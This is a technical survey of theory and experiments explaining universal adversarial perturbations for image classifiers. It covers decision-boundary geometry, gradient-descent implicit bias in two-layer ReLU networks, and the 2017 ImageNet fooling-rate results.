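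For h = 0.2 the balls overlap heavily, but the classifier is still accurate in high dimensions because most of each ball's volume lies close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary, just as most of a sphere's area lies close to its equator. Sutton and colleagues' Theorem 4 bounds the error rate by ½A(1 − h²)^(d/2), which is less than one in ten million for h = 0.2, A = 1 and d = 784.

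The same concentration makes the inputs easy to attack, since nearly all of them are about 0.2 from the boundary. By Theorem 5, the share of inputs that a perturbation of length ε can push into the wrong class is at least

1 − ½A(1 − (ε − h)²)^(d/2),

for ε between h and 1 + h. At ε = 0.3 this is 99%. An attacker can find the right direction from the gradient of the loss, because Theorem 7 shows that for this classifier the gradient always points straight along the first axis.

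That direction is the same for every input of a class, so one vector can do the work of all the tailored ones. Theorem 8 expresses this through pairs of inputs. Draw x and z at random from the same class, and consider every perturbation that pushes z across the boundary and at least a distance γ beyond it. The probability that all of these perturbations also make the classifier get x wrong is at least

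(1 − A(1 − γ²/4)^(d/2))².

The proof only needs to compare first coordinates, which a perturbation changes by the same amount for both inputs. If z ends up γ past the boundary, x crosses too unless it started more than γ further back than z. The theorem bounds the probability of a gap larger than γ by requiring both inputs to be within γ/2 of the plane through their ball's centre.

With A = 1, d = 784 and γ = 0.2, the bound is 96%. The true figure is about 99.996%, because the first coordinates of two inputs from the same class typically differ by only about 0.05. For A = 10, the bound drops to 65%, but increasing γ to 0.3 raises it to 99.7%.

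As with any two-class linear classifier, one vector can fool only one of the classes. Adding 0.3 along the first axis moves 99.7% of the negative class across the decision boundary. If the classes are equally common, this gives a fooling rate of about 50% and a target rate of 99.9%.

Sutton and colleagues also allow a bumpy boundary. Let α be the boundary's greatest distance from a plane and L its steepest slope. For perturbations of length up to ε, their general theorem replaces γ/2 with γ/2 − Lε − α. If L = 0.1, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.3, this margin is positive only when a perturbation pushes z more than 0.16 past the boundary.

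### Why random directions work in one model only

In the two-ball model, a random perturbation of length 0.3 almost never changes a prediction to a wrong one. Sutton and colleagues' Theorem 6 draws the perturbation uniformly from a ball of radius ε and bounds the share of inputs that end up misclassified by

A(1 − (h/(1 + ε))²)^(d/2).

For h = 0.2, A = 1, d = 784 and ε = 0.3, this is less than one in 10,000, and the true share is a few in a hundred million. In the first model, a random vector of the same length moves more than 99.9% of the inputs out of the ball.

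The main reason is the shape of the boundary. When the boundary is flat, as in the earlier linear example, a random vector typically has to be 28 times as long as one pointing straight at it, which here means a length of about 5.6. In the first model the boundary surrounds the data, so a long enough step in any direction crosses it. Even a step perpendicular to the input makes the input longer, because of the ε² term.

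The average distance to the boundary also differs, at 0.0013 in the first model and about 0.2 in the second. To separate the effect of distance from that of shape, we can give the first model the same margin as the second by spreading its inputs through a ball of radius 0.8 inside the unit ball. A random vector of length 0.65 then moves about 95% of them out of the unit ball. This vector is several times longer than the one needed without the added margin, but still far shorter than the random vectors that a flat boundary requires.

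Random perturbations also change more predictions when the flat model has no margin, but the effect is limited. Sutton and colleagues divide a ball into two halves, one for each class, with the decision boundary along the cut. They prove that the share of predictions changed by random perturbations of a fixed length ε then stays above a positive constant as the dimension d grows. For large d, the share is about arctan(ε)/π, or 9% at ε = 0.3.

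The models also differ in how dimension affects the best universal vector. In the first, its length shrinks towards zero as 1/√d. In the second, its length can't fall much below h, the distance of typical inputs from the boundary, and high dimension helps the attacker mainly by letting an accurate classifier have a small h. With 150,528 dimensions and h = 0.01, the classifier is right on more than 99.99% of inputs, yet a vector of length 0.015 along the first axis moves 97% of one class across the boundary.

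In a 2023 paper, Sutton and colleagues compared random noise with tailored perturbations on real networks. For each image, they searched along the gradient for the shortest perturbation that changed the prediction, then tried 2,000 random ones up to several times as long. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, at least one random perturbation fooled the network for a median of 2.6% of the vulnerable test images when the noise was up to five times as long, and 41% when it was up to ten times as long. On ImageNet, the figures at up to ten times the length were 2.5% for ResNet50 and 1.4% for VGG19.

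These results show that random noise is a poor way to find adversarial perturbations, but not which model the networks resemble. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, an input at the average distance from the surface of a unit ball would also resist random noise ten times as long as that distance. At that length, the sphere's curvature contributes less than 2% of the outward movement needed to cross the surface.

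## Two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent

A classifier can be accurate on well-separated data and still have its decision boundary close to every input. Suppose the data form k clusters whose centres μ₁, …, μ_k are perpendicular unit vectors, and each centre has a label y_j of 1 or −1. A simple linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where

w = (y₁μ₁ + … + y_kμ_k) / √k.

Dividing by √k gives w length 1. The score of μ_j is y_j/√k, so the classifier labels every centre correctly, at a distance of 1/√k from the boundary. Adding −r·w, which has norm r, lowers every score by r. Once r exceeds 1/√k, or 0.1 for k = 100, every positive centre moves to the negative class.

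A classifier that uses the label of the nearest centre is just as accurate but much harder to attack. If half of the 100 centres are positive, a single vector must have length 0.99 to move all the positive centres to the negative class, which is close to the earlier threshold near 1 for one prototype per class. The linear classifier is much easier to attack because w has a component along every centre. The attack changes the input's component along each of the 100 centres by only 0.01, and the classifier adds up all the changes.

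A neural network could learn either kind of boundary from these data, but several theorems show that gradient descent tends to produce the weaker kind in two-layer networks.

### What gradient descent favours

A two-layer ReLU network computes

N(x) = Σ v_j · max(0, w_j·x + b_j)

and predicts the sign of N(x). Each term is a neuron, with a weight vector w_j, a bias b_j and an output weight v_j. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z). A neuron is active when w_j·x + b_j is above zero. Positive neurons, those with v_j above zero, raise the output when active, and negative neurons lower it.

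Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce a loss. Many settings of the weights usually fit the training data, and the tendency of a training method to reach some of them rather than others is its implicit bias. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, characterised this bias for gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With the logistic or exponential loss, once the training loss is low enough, the weights keep growing and their direction approaches a stationary point of this problem:

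minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i·N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training input x_i.

Here θ is the list of all weights and biases. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the best solution.

The problem maximises a margin defined as the size of the output relative to the size of the weights, not as the distance between inputs and the boundary. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example of how the two can conflict. Rescaled to the unit-length centres above, the example compares two networks with one neuron per centre and v_j = y_j. The first uses w_j = 2μ_j and b_j = −1, and the second uses w_j = μ_j and b_j = 0. Both output exactly y_j at each centre, but the second has smaller weights and no biases, so it does better on the minimisation problem.

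In the first network, each centre activates only its own neuron and is 0.5 away from activating any other. No perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change a prediction. In the second network, each centre is at the activation threshold of every other neuron, so adding a small multiple of every negative centre to a positive one activates all the negative neurons.

| Classifier | r needed to move every positive centre, half of them positive | k = 100 |
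|---|---|---|
| Linear, label-weighted sum | 1/√k | 0.10 |
| Network without biases | about √(2/k) | 0.14 |
| Network with biases of −1 | √(k/(k + 2)) | 0.99 |

The negative biases protect the first network, and minimising the weights tends to remove them.

### Many clusters, one short vector

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove that this weakness appears in every network that gradient flow can approach in this way, for clustered data with noise. Each input is a cluster centre of length √d plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, where σ is at most 1. The k clusters are equally common, and all inputs from a cluster have the same label. The centres must be nearly perpendicular, in the sense that

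k · (q + 4σ√d·ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d·ln d + 1) / 10,

where q is the largest absolute product μ_i·μ_j between two different centres. The training set needs at least k·ln²d examples, enough to include every cluster with high probability.

Let c be a lower bound on the share of clusters in each class, so c = ½ if the classes are equal. Their Theorem 4.2 states that, with high probability over the training set, there is a vector

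z = η·(y₁μ₁ + … + y_kμ_k), with ‖z‖ = O(√(d/(c²k))),

such that x − y·z gets a different prediction from x for nearly every new input x with label y. The notation O(·) hides a constant factor. Typical inputs have length √(d(1 + σ²)), which is between √d and √(2d), so the relative size r is at most of order 1/(c√k). It falls with the number of clusters, not directly with the dimension.

The perturbation in the theorem subtracts z from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. A universal perturbation must use the same sign for every input, so its fooling rate is again about 50% if the classes are equal in size.

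The proof starts from the conditions for a stationary point, which make each weight vector a weighted sum of training inputs:

w_j = v_j · Σ λ_i y_i s_ij x_i.

The multipliers λ_i are never negative, and s_ij is 1 if input i activates neuron j and 0 if it doesn't (if w_j·x_i + b_j is exactly zero, s_ij can be any value from 0 to 1). So the weight vector of a positive neuron points towards positive inputs and away from negative ones, while that of a negative neuron does the opposite. Because the centres are nearly perpendicular, subtracting z from x can't increase w_j·x + b_j for any positive neuron or decrease it for any negative neuron.

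Some negative neurons may be inactive at a positive input, so slightly increasing their input doesn't change their output. The proof therefore splits z into two steps in the same direction. The first brings every negative neuron at least to the point of activation. During the second, all the negative neurons are active, and the network's output falls at no less than a guaranteed rate. This guarantee holds because the negative neurons must produce an output of −1 or less for training inputs in every negative cluster, which requires their combined weights to have a substantial component along each cluster's centre. With at least ck negative clusters, the effects of these components add up as in the linear classifier.

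The attacker needs to know only the cluster centres and their labels. The same z works for any network width and any stationary point that training approaches, so it transfers between networks trained on the same kind of data.

### How much the constants matter

The hidden constant is large. For exactly perpendicular centres without noise, the formulas in the proof by Frei and colleagues give r of about 9/(c√k) in high dimensions. With equal classes this is 18/√k, which is below 1 only when there are more than 324 clusters. Much of the excess comes from the proof's allowance for noise. If the noise is left out, the same argument with tighter bounds gives roughly 2/√k, or 0.2 for 100 clusters.

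The condition on the centres is also demanding. For 100 exactly perpendicular centres, it requires about 44,000 dimensions if σ = 1/√d, which makes the noise only about 1 in length, and more than eight billion dimensions if σ = 1, which makes the noise about as long as the centres. The proof assumes these conditions, but the attack may well work when they don't hold.

Theorem 4.1 in the same paper constructs a more robust network for the same data, with one neuron per cluster, where w_j = 4μ_j/d and b_j = −2. It classifies nearly all inputs correctly, and when d is large, changing its prediction on nearly all of them takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. This corresponds to r of at least 0.125 when the noise is small and 0.09 when σ = 1. As k grows, the guaranteed length stays a fixed fraction of the input length, while the universal perturbation for the trained network shrinks.

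The assumptions also make the data linearly separable, so a flat boundary can divide the classes. A linear classifier whose weights are the label-weighted sum of the cluster centres is almost always correct. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results also hold for many more clusters, when no flat boundary could separate the classes. They also prove that the networks are accurate on new inputs, so the same implicit bias that prevents harmful overfitting leaves them open to attack.

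### The earlier theorem and its experiments

The 2022 theorem by Vardi and colleagues treats each training input as its own cluster, without noise. It assumes m training inputs of length √d with

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(q + 1)),

where q is now the largest absolute product between two different training inputs. The vector z is a multiple of the label-weighted sum of the inputs, and its length is at most of order √(d/(c²m)), where c now refers to the share of training inputs in each class. Subtracting z from any positive training input, or adding it to any negative one, changes the prediction.

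If the inputs are perpendicular, m can be as large as (d + 1)/3, and r then shrinks as 1/√d. Inputs drawn at random from the sphere have larger inner products, so the theorem covers only about √d/ln d of them, and r shrinks more slowly, roughly as d^(−1/4). The theorem also applies only to training inputs, a gap that Frei and colleagues filled.

The 2022 experiments went well beyond the limit on m. The researchers drew inputs from spheres in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, gave them random labels, and trained networks until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. The largest training sets had d^1.5 inputs, or about 31,600 for d = 1,000. For at least 92% of the training inputs, the size of the network's output was within 10% of the smallest. A perturbation in a single direction, with its sign chosen by class, changed the predictions for all of these inputs at a length far below √d. The required length was almost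 the same for networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons.

Because the training labels were random, these networks could only memorise them and had no pattern to generalise to new inputs. The experiments therefore support the claim about training inputs but can't show how a universal perturbation affects new ones.

### Directions that the data never use

A network can also be open to attack in directions in which the data don't vary. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) assumes that all inputs lie in a linear subspace of dimension d − ℓ. Real images nearly satisfy this assumption. In MNIST, 153 of 784 dimensions contain 95% of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 do.

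Gradient descent changes each weight vector w_j only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the part of w_j perpendicular to the subspace containing those inputs keeps its random starting value. This part has no effect on genuine inputs, but it affects the network's output once a perturbation moves an input out of the subspace.

For an input with a positive output, the attacker adds up these leftover parts over the negative neurons and subtracts those of the positive ones. In high dimensions the random parts are nearly perpendicular to one another, so moving in this direction raises the inputs of the negative neurons and lowers those of the positive neurons. The direction is the same for every input in the subspace, apart from its sign, but the length that the theorem guarantees to be sufficient depends on the input:

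‖p‖ ≤ 8√2 · |N(x)| · √(d/ℓ) / a.

Here a is the number of active neurons that oppose the current prediction, divided by the total number of neurons. An input with a larger output or fewer active opposing neurons may need a longer vector. Lengthening the vector keeps moving the network's output in the same direction, so one vector long enough to flip the prediction for the hardest positive input does so for all positive inputs, if they all have active opposing neurons.

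The bound is about 45 when the output is 1, a = ¼ and the subspace is much smaller than the whole space. If inputs have length √d, r is 1.6 in 784 dimensions and 0.12 in 150,528. The proof also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d) for a network of m neurons. For d = 784 and a 32-dimensional subspace, the network can therefore have at most three neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their proof technique.

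A defender who knows the subspace can remove this perturbation by projecting every input onto that subspace. Projection wouldn't stop the attack on clustered data, because z is a linear combination of the cluster centres, so projecting onto their span leaves it unchanged.

Starting from smaller random weights also helps. The usual standard deviation is 1/√d, and reducing it to 1/(d√2) lowers the upper bound on the network's sensitivity in the unused directions to 1/√d. For inputs of length √d with outputs around 1, this sensitivity corresponds to perturbations about as long as the inputs. L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared weights, has a similar effect because it shrinks the leftover parts at every step.

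Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network on two datasets, including MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. They attacked 200 inputs from each dataset, with a separate perturbation for every input. Smaller starting weights increased the perturbation length needed for attacks outside the subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace.

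### Feature averaging

The theorems about stationary points describe where training ends up after infinitely many steps. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, show that ordinary gradient descent creates the same weakness in a finite number of steps. They use exactly perpendicular centres of length √d, noise with σ = 1, small random starting weights and fixed output weights. Each positive neuron comes to point along the average of the positive centres, and each negative neuron along the average of the negative ones. The network then behaves almost like a multiple of

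max(0, Σ₊ μ_j·x) − max(0, Σ₋ μ_j·x),

where the sums run over the positive and negative centres. Min and Vidal had conjectured this outcome, and the proof confirms it for this setting.

When the centres have unit length, the formula's first term is 1 and its second is 0 at a positive centre. Subtracting s times the label-weighted sum of all the centres lowers the first term by s for each positive cluster and raises the second by s for each negative one. The output reaches zero at s = 1/k, where the perturbation has length 1/√k. This norm threshold is the same as the linear classifier's, so averaging loses the advantage of having a separate neuron for each cluster.

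More detailed labels can prevent this. If the network learns to predict which cluster an input belongs to, and the clusters are combined into two classes only afterwards, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier resists perturbations of order √d, a fixed fraction of the input's norm. This result depends on gradient descent as well as the labels, because Li and colleagues also construct a network that predicts the clusters with very low training loss but is as easy to attack as the averaging network.

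The proof requires the input dimension d to be at least of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is ten billion dimensions, up to a constant factor. In an experiment with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions, the neurons still averaged the cluster centres when the network was trained on two labels and separated them when it was trained on ten.

The researchers also trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained one version on two classes (odd and even digits, or two groups of five object types) and another on all ten classes, then combined the second version's outputs into two. The version trained on ten classes was more accurate under attack on both datasets. These attacks computed a separate perturbation for each image, so the experiment doesn't measure how much larger a universal perturbation would have to be.

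Kou, Chen and Gu (2023) prove in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* that, when the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, gradient descent eventually gives them all the same margin relative to the size of the weights. The weight vectors also become concentrated in a few directions, as measured by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values of the weight matrix divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank stays below a constant however many neurons the network has, and is about 2 for exactly perpendicular inputs. An attacker therefore has few directions to search, though the stable rank doesn't determine how long the perturbation must be.

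Two papers examine implicit bias under other training objectives. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) studies regression with the squared loss. For networks with one or two neurons and high-dimensional data, it finds that the solution depends on a subset of the training examples determined by the data, unlike in linear models. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies logistic regression, a linear classifier, with perturbations bounded in the maximum norm. When training includes the attack, gradient descent tends towards the direction with the largest robust margin, so its implicit bias favours robustness.

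## ImageNet classifiers: the 2017 experiment and its explanation

The theorems on two-layer networks assume data far simpler than photographs. For large image classifiers, the main evidence comes from experiments, starting with the one in which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues discovered universal perturbations (released in 2016 and published at a conference in 2017). For each of six well-known networks, they found a single vector, about 4% as long as an average photograph, that changed most of the network's predictions. None of the several explanations proposed since then fully accounts for how short these vectors are.

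### Building the vector one image at a time

The algorithm needs a set of images, full access to the network, a limit ξ on the norm of the vector and a target fooling rate. It starts with v = 0 and takes the images in turn:

1. It adds v to the image. If the prediction changes, it goes on to the next image.
2. Otherwise it runs *DeepFool* on the perturbed image x + v, which gives roughly the shortest extra vector Δv that changes the prediction.
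3. It adds Δv to v.
4. If v now exceeds the limit, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector that doesn't. For the Euclidean norm this means shrinking v to length ξ. For the maximum norm it means cutting back every coordinate that lies outside the range from −ξ to ξ.

After the last image, the algorithm measures the fooling rate over the whole set and makes another pass if the rate is below the target. One pass is often not enough, because a step that fools one image can undo the effect on another. With two equally common classes and a flat boundary, the fooling rate cannot exceed 50%, so the algorithm would never stop if the target were higher.

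The algorithm looks for a vector within the limit, not the shortest one that works, and it finds a different vector when the images come in a different order. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five vectors for GoogLeNet by reordering the images. The patterns looked alike, but the cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1, so the vectors were nearly perpendicular.

### Fooling rates on six networks

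The researchers built each vector from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 images of the validation set. These are the fooling rates on the validation images:

| Network | Euclidean norm up to 2,000 | Maximum norm up to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
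| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The rates on the images used to build the vectors were at most 2.4 percentage points higher, so the vectors had not merely adapted to those images.

On four of the networks, the maximum-norm vector did worse than the Euclidean one, although its limit allows a Euclidean length nearly twice as large. The algorithm seems to be part of the reason. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) used a different algorithm with the same limit of 10 and reported fooling rates between 92% and 98% on those four networks.

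The number of images needed also depends on the algorithm. With only 500 images, which can cover at most half of the thousand classes, the 2017 algorithm still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. Ye and colleagues reached 88% on the same network with 32 images, which they randomly rotated and flipped for variety.

A vector built for one network also fools others, though less often. In the 2017 experiment, the maximum-norm vectors had fooling rates between 39% and 74% on networks they were not built for. The VGG-16 vector did best overall, fooling each of the other five networks on at least 55% of images. All six networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Vectors transfer poorly to the newer vision transformers, which work differently. Ye and colleagues found that their vectors for convolutional networks fooled the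 transformer DeiT-B on at most 15% of images, while the vector for DeiT-B fooled the convolutional networks on 33% to 57%.

### The vector's length relative to the input

The ratio r = 0.04 is the limit of 2,000 divided by 50,000, the average length of a raw image. But the software usually subtracts the dataset's average colour before passing an image to these networks, which shortens the image but not the perturbation.

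With 150,528 coordinates, a norm of 50,000 corresponds to a root-mean-square pixel value of 129. The average values of red, green and blue in ImageNet are about 124, 116 and 104, with a root mean square of 115. Subtracting these averages leaves a root mean square of √(129² − 115²), or about 58, which corresponds to a norm of about 23,000. The same vector of length 2,000 is then roughly 0.09 times as long as the input.

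The longest vector that the maximum-norm limit allows, at 3,880, is 0.08 of the raw image and 0.17 of the image after subtraction.

The ratio to the raw image is the natural one for judging whether a person would notice the pattern. The ratio to the subtracted image is better for comparing the experiment with theorems about inputs of length 1, because that image is closer to what the network receives. If the software also rescaled the subtracted image to length 1, the vector would turn a typical input by about 5°, compared with 2.3° for the raw image.

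### Dominant labels

The 2017 attack had no target class, but the labels it produced followed a pattern. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with one point for each label and an arrow from label i to label j if the perturbation moved most images of class i to class j. The graph split into separate groups, and within each group most arrows led to a single label, which they called dominant.

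Ye and colleagues later measured how strong the effect is, using their own untargeted vectors with a maximum norm of 10. The table gives the share of all perturbed images that the classifiers assigned to the most common label and to the five most common labels.

| Network | Most common label | Five most common |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93% | 96% |
| ResNet-152 | 86% | 93% |
| GoogLeNet | 82% | 84% |
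| DeiT-B | 79% | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 51% | 92% |
| AlexNet | 35% | 61% |

The first column is in effect a target rate for a class the algorithm picked by itself, which on VGG-16 was brain coral.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which they call "high volume classification regions" on their conference poster. They did not measure any volumes. The earlier example of a class scattered over the sphere in tiny patches shows that a large volume would not be enough by itself. It doesn't seem to be necessary either. When Ye and colleagues aimed their attack on VGG-16 at ten other classes chosen at random, the target rate was still between 73% and 84%, compared with 94% for brain coral.

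One proposed explanation is neural collapse. Late in training, the numbers in a network's last hidden layer become almost the same for all images of a class, so a perturbation that fools a few of these images should fool most of the others. Consistent with this, cutting the training set from fifty images per class to one lowered the fooling rate by less than a percentage point on all six convolutional networks tested. But the averages of different classes stay well apart under neural collapse, so it can explain why one vector works on a whole class but does not by itself explain why one vector works on nearly all thousand classes.

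### Between one shared direction and none

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the universal vector for CaffeNet with random noise. At a length of 2,000, the universal vector fooled the network on 85% of the validation images and a random vector fooled it on 10%. They also tried a perturbation tailored to one randomly chosen image (computed in two ways), the sum of the tailored perturbations for many images, and the average image of the dataset. According to the poster, none of these fooled the network on more than 45% of images at equal length.

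For most images, random noise has to be about 20,000 long to change the prediction, or 40% of the length of the image. In theory this is √d times the distance to the decision boundary, so the distance is about 20,000/388, or 52, which is a tenth of a percent of the image's length. (The 10% that shorter noise does fool are presumably images much closer to a boundary.)

These figures indicate how much the direction of the shortest path to the boundary varies between images. If it were the same for every image, a universal vector of length 52 would be enough for a typical image, whereas with directions that had nothing in common, the best universal vector would be about as long as random noise, 20,000. The actual vector is 39 times as long as the shortest path and a tenth as long as the noise.

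The agreement is therefore real but slight. Where the boundary is flat, a vector of length 2,000 crosses it if its component along the shortest path is at least 52. This requires a cosine of at least 0.026, or an angle of at most 88.5°. A random vector typically has a cosine of 0.0026 in absolute value, and the sign is equally likely to be right or wrong. An explanation of universal perturbations has to account for a cosine ten times larger than chance, with the right sign, for most images at once.

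### Flat boundaries with normals in a small subspace

The shortest path from an image to the boundary meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction is the boundary's normal there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed these normals for the validation images on CaffeNet, scaled them to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of a matrix indicate how many directions are needed to describe its columns well. They fell quickly for the normals, whereas they decline slowly for random columns, so a small number of directions accounts for much of the variation in the normals.

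As a test, the researchers picked a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the 100 leading directions. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of images not used in the calculation, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space.

Assuming flat boundaries gives almost the same figure. If the normals lay entirely within the 100-dimensional subspace and pointed evenly in all directions there, the random vector's component along a given normal would have a standard deviation of 2,000/√100 = 200 and would exceed 52 for about 40% of images. The close match is partly luck, since the normals don't lie entirely in the subspace and the distance varies from image to image. But such a shared subspace is clearly enough to make random vectors several times more effective. The algorithm does better because it chooses its direction within the subspace instead of drawing one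 at random.

In their later analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned the observation into a theorem. Take the distance to the boundary as the unit of length, and suppose that the projection of every normal onto some m-dimensional subspace has length at least 1 − τ. If the boundary is flat near the images, their Theorem 1 guarantees a universal direction of length at most

√(em) / (δ(1 − τ)),

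where δ is again the share of inputs on which the attack may fail. For linear classifiers with L classes m is L − 1, which gives the bound already met for prototypes. The proof draws a vector at random from the subspace. A component along any one normal is then typically 1/√m of the vector's length, so the vector must be of order √m to cover a distance of 1.

The theorem guarantees a universal perturbation only at a much greater length than the experiment needed. With m = 100, δ = 0.15 and τ = 0, that length is 110 times the distance to the boundary, or about 5,700 for ImageNet. But the subspace that holds nearly all of the normals has far more than 100 dimensions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that its dimension typically exceeds the number of classes, and even for m = 999 the bound is about 18,000, hardly shorter than random noise. They conclude that the flat model doesn't fully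 explain how vulnerable deep networks are.

The theorem also concerns universal directions, whereas the vectors in the ImageNet experiment had the same sign for every image.

### Shared directions in which the boundary curves

Their second explanation avoids both problems by allowing the boundary to curve. A step at right angles to the shortest path from an image to the boundary never crosses a flat boundary, because it runs parallel to it, but eventually crosses one that curves around the image. If the image is at distance 1 from the boundary and its class region lies inside a disc of radius R that touches the boundary at the nearest point, then by Pythagoras' theorem a step of length √(2R − 1) is enough to cross. For R = 50 this is about 10.

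A step in the opposite direction also crosses the decision boundary, so the attacker no longer has to choose a sign. The normals can point in any direction, because the attack doesn't move along them.

Theorem 2 of the 2017 analysis assumes an m-dimensional subspace in which most directions curve in this way for almost every image. More exactly, take the plane through the shortest path and a random direction v from the subspace. With probability at least 1 − β, the class region in that plane lies within a disc whose curvature is set by a number κ. (The formulas make the radius 1/(2κ), though a caption in the paper gives it as 1/κ.) Then some vector with a fooling rate of at least 1 − δ − β has a length of at most

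√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ.

The second term is the sideways step just described. The first accounts for vectors that point partly away from the boundary, a risk that shrinks as m grows. A larger subspace therefore helps the attacker here, whereas in Theorem 1 it makes the guaranteed vector longer.

The curvature needn't be strong. For κ = 0.01, m = 100 and δ = 0.15, the bound is 33 times the distance to the boundary, or about 1,700 on ImageNet, close to the experiment's 2,000. The disc's radius in this example is 50 times the image's distance from the boundary. The values of κ and m are only illustrative, because the analysis doesn't estimate them for an ImageNet network.

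Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested a small network, LeNet, on CIFAR-10. They averaged the boundary's curvature over 100 training images and kept the directions with the highest average. For images outside the training set, the boundary also curved inwards in most of these directions. Random vectors from this subspace, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs, fooled nearly 85% of the validation images, about as well as the original algorithm did with at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse at the same length, which is the best evidence that curvature explains something the flat model does not.

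A second network trained on CIFAR-10 partly shared the subspace, which could explain why universal perturbations transfer. For ImageNet, the evidence is mainly pictures of cross-sections. The boundary curves strongly towards the image along the universal perturbation for CaffeNet but is nearly flat along random directions.

Later measurements complicate this account. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, calculated the boundary's curvature near 50 CIFAR-10 test images for ResNet classifiers. In ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary bent away from the image, even within the directions in which it was closest. This result is compatible with Theorem 2, which needs inward curvature only in certain shared directions, because Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative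 curvature at every boundary point. However, they built a separate set of directions for each image, so they didn't test whether any are shared. They interpret their findings as supporting the link between curvature and vulnerability, because networks trained to resist attacks had flatter boundaries.

The measured curvature describes the boundary right next to one point, but the theorem assumes that the whole class region, out to the full length of the perturbation, stays inside the disc.

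### A bound from margins and gradients

Dohmatob and colleagues criticise the curvature theorem because its condition refers to the nearest boundary point of each image, which makes it hard to check. Apart from their result for bounded class regions, their own bound uses quantities that anyone with access to the network can compute at the images themselves.

They consider a classifier with two classes and a score f that is positive for the class under attack. The margin of an input is

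m(x) = f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖,

where ∇f is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. This is the distance to the boundary if the score keeps falling at its present rate. The second quantity is the alignment between the gradient and the attacker's direction, measured as the absolute cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the alignment is at least α on all but a share η of the inputs. If the gradients are strong enough and change slowly enough over the length ε of the perturbation, then Theorem 3 gives

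fooling rate ≥ P( m(x) ≤ αε/2 ) − η.

The factor of 2 allows for changes in the gradient along the perturbation. If the boundary is flat, the exact condition is m(x) ≤ αε, which gave the cosine of 0.026 for ImageNet. The bound predicts that a short vector works when margins are small and gradients at different inputs share even a slight common component.

To find a good direction, Dohmatob and colleagues take the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the gradient directions. If its eigenvalue is s (at most 1), the alignment is at least α on all but a share (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of the inputs. That share is at least 1 − s, so the guaranteed fooling rate is at most s. To guarantee 85%, one direction would have to account for 85% of the gradients' total squared length, but on ImageNet the eigenvalues are spread over a long tail of directions.

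Adding more directions raises the total, but the attacker can then combine them differently for each input, so the perturbation is no longer universal. Even with one direction, the bound applies to a looser definition of fooling rate, which doesn't fix the vector's sign and length.

The measured fooling rates stayed above the bound, as expected, but the experiments used only simulated inputs and the handwritten digits 0 and 8, so the bound has not been tested on a network with a thousand classes. The slow-change condition is also hard to apply to ReLU networks, because their gradients jump wherever a neuron switches on or off. For these networks, Dohmatob and colleagues instead require the gradient to stay nearly constant around each input. They prove that this holds for wide networks with random hidden weights and report seeing it in trained ones.

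### A strong feature in a noisy background

A different kind of explanation concerns what the network detects in the perturbation. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), Zhang, Benz and colleagues fed an image, a perturbation and their sum separately into VGG-19. They compared the three lists of a thousand class scores (logits) using the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

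The first test of the method was to add pairs of photographs together. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of these cases, that photograph was the one with the higher correlation.

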